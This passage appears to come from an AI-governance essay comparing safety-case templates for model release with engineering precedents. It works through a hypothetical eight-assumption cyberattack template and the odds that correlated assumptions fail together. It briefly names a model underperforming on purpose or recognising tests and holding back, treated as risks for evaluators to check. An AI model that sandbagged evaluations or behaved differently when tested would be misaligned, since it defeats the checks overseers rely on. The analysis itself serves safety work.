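| Product-class template | That the authors know the hazards of the whole class | The regulator | Yes, but it relies on the manufacturer's evidence | The product, while the limit stays fixed |
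| AI template drafted before training | The model's range of abilities, and how well the safeguards will work | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Only partly, and the developer decides what to release | The conditions of release, the model or the choice of template |

The column on independence shows that an AI developer acting as both supplier and integrator loses the check that a separate integrator provides. A carmaker that overlooks an assumption of use may have to pay for the accident, so it has its own reason to read the supplier's manual carefully. An AI developer writes the assumptions, checks them and decides what to do if they fail.

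Several proposals would give the buyer's role to someone else. Buhl and colleagues describe a red team that can reject a safety case and send it back before it reaches the decision-maker. Lee and colleagues want a government body or an accredited company to check that the evidence is genuine and the safeguards still work. Greenblatt doubts that outsiders would always do better than employees at companies with strong safety teams, but thinks it helps that outsiders have no conflict of interest. It is also easier to criticise a company for turning away a particular outside reviewer than for how it staffs an internal team.

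### Which precedent fits best

The safety element out of context is a good precedent for recording every assumption with its reason and assigning someone to check it, but its procedure suits a part whose behaviour engineers have already established. A weak contract is a better fit for a model whose abilities are unknown, because it holds only in some cases and its author does not need to know which. A developer could write "if non-experts using the model score below this limit, this kind of release is acceptable" and drop the contract if they scored higher. The wheel loader study showed the danger of dropping contracts this way, since the finished argument did not mention the requirements that the engineers had dropped.

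A product-class template adds a safeguard, because someone else sets a limit before the results are in. But the template depends on a history of similar products, and a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model in its class could.

The conditional certificate is probably the closest fit, because it prepares for several outcomes. For a model, the guarantees might range from general release, through release to approved customers only, to no release. A disappointing test result would then lead to a decision that somebody had already considered calmly. The fit is poor on speed, because a laser scanner can detect someone approaching in a tenth of a second, while a thorough test of a model's hacking ability can take days or weeks. Automatic checks during operation would therefore suit conditions such as "the monitor is running" much better than conditions about ability.

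### A template that fails in one place

A hypothetical template for releasing a model through the company's own servers shows how the matching steps for car components would work for AI. The template claims that the model would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and it rests on eight assumptions. That is a modest number, because Clymer and colleagues list six claims that a standard inability argument needs, and this template also covers monitoring and withdrawal.

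| | Assumption | What the company finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With safeguards off, non-experts using the model solve at most 8 of 40 hacking exercises | They solve 11 |
| 2 | The evaluators got close to the model's best performance | A second team does no better |
| 3 | The model did not underperform on purpose | Its score is not below the trend for earlier models |
| 4 | Better tools will add at most 5 exercises within a year | This was true of earlier models |
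| 5 | The model runs only on the company's servers | True |
| 6 | Customers cannot train the model further | True |
| 7 | Monitoring recognises a new kind of attack within ten days | True in a drill |
| 8 | The company can withdraw the model within a day | True in a drill |

The company first finds that it needs another argument for biological weapons, because the template covers only cyberattacks. It then checks the eight assumptions and finds that the first is false.

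Next it asks whether the difference matters, which it can answer only if the template records the reason for the limit. In the earlier example with 40 exercises, the claim fails if non-experts using the model solve 14. The limit is 8 because better tools might add 5 within a year, for a total of 13. For this model the total would be 11 + 5 = 16, so the difference matters.

The company might still try to rescue the argument by releasing the model for six months and then testing again. If tools improve steadily, non-experts would reach 14 only after (14 − 11) / 5 = 0.6 years, or about seven months. This may be reasonable, but the company would be choosing its standard after seeing the result, which the template was meant to prevent. The objection would not apply if the template had included a six-month release as a lesser guarantee from the start, with its own limit of 11.

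Otherwise the company can add a safety measure, such as offering the model only to customers it has vetted. The company would then argue that the model is safe because of who can use it, rather than because of what it cannot do. It would need evidence that the vetting works, and would have to check whether the monitoring still suits the new group of customers. The ability test results would remain valid.

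The company could also change the model. Training it to refuse hacking requests would not help with the first assumption, which concerns the model with safeguards off. Removing the ability would require more substantial retraining, and the company would then have to check assumptions 1 to 4 again because the model would be different. As with the car component, it is usually simpler to change something outside the model. If no change is good enough, the company has to use another template or not release the model.

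### How likely eight assumptions are to hold

The earlier calculation for eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, applies to these assumptions too, and a longer template does much worse:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66 for eight assumptions and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for twenty.

If each assumption has a 95% chance of being true, a template with twenty assumptions would have one false assumption on average. If a template has eight independent assumptions, a company would need to be about 99.4% sure of each to be 95% sure of all eight. Few claims about a new model warrant that much confidence.

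But the assumptions are unlikely to be independent. If the model recognises tests and holds back, the first three could all be false at once. A launch deadline could also lead the same staff to rush several checks. To see the effect, suppose that there is a 4% chance of a shared cause that makes every assumption false, that each assumption still has a 95% chance of being true overall, and that any remaining failures are independent.

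| | Independent assumptions | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All eight hold | 66% | 88% |
| All twenty hold | 36% | 78% |
| Two particular assumptions are both false | 0.25% | 4% |
| If one is false, a particular other one is false too | 5% | 80% |

In the first two rows, the failures overlap, so more cases have no failure at all. But the shared cause is much worse for a company that relies on one safeguard to back up another, because the chance that both fail is 16 times as high as it would be if they were independent. The designers of Ariane 5 had this problem with their two identical navigation systems.

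The last row is a reason to be suspicious of a template once one of its assumptions has failed. In the example, the company should find out why the model did better than the template assumed. If the template underestimated how fast models were improving, assumption 4 may make the same mistake about tools. The figure of five exercises a year could then be too low, and the plan to release the model for six months depends on it.
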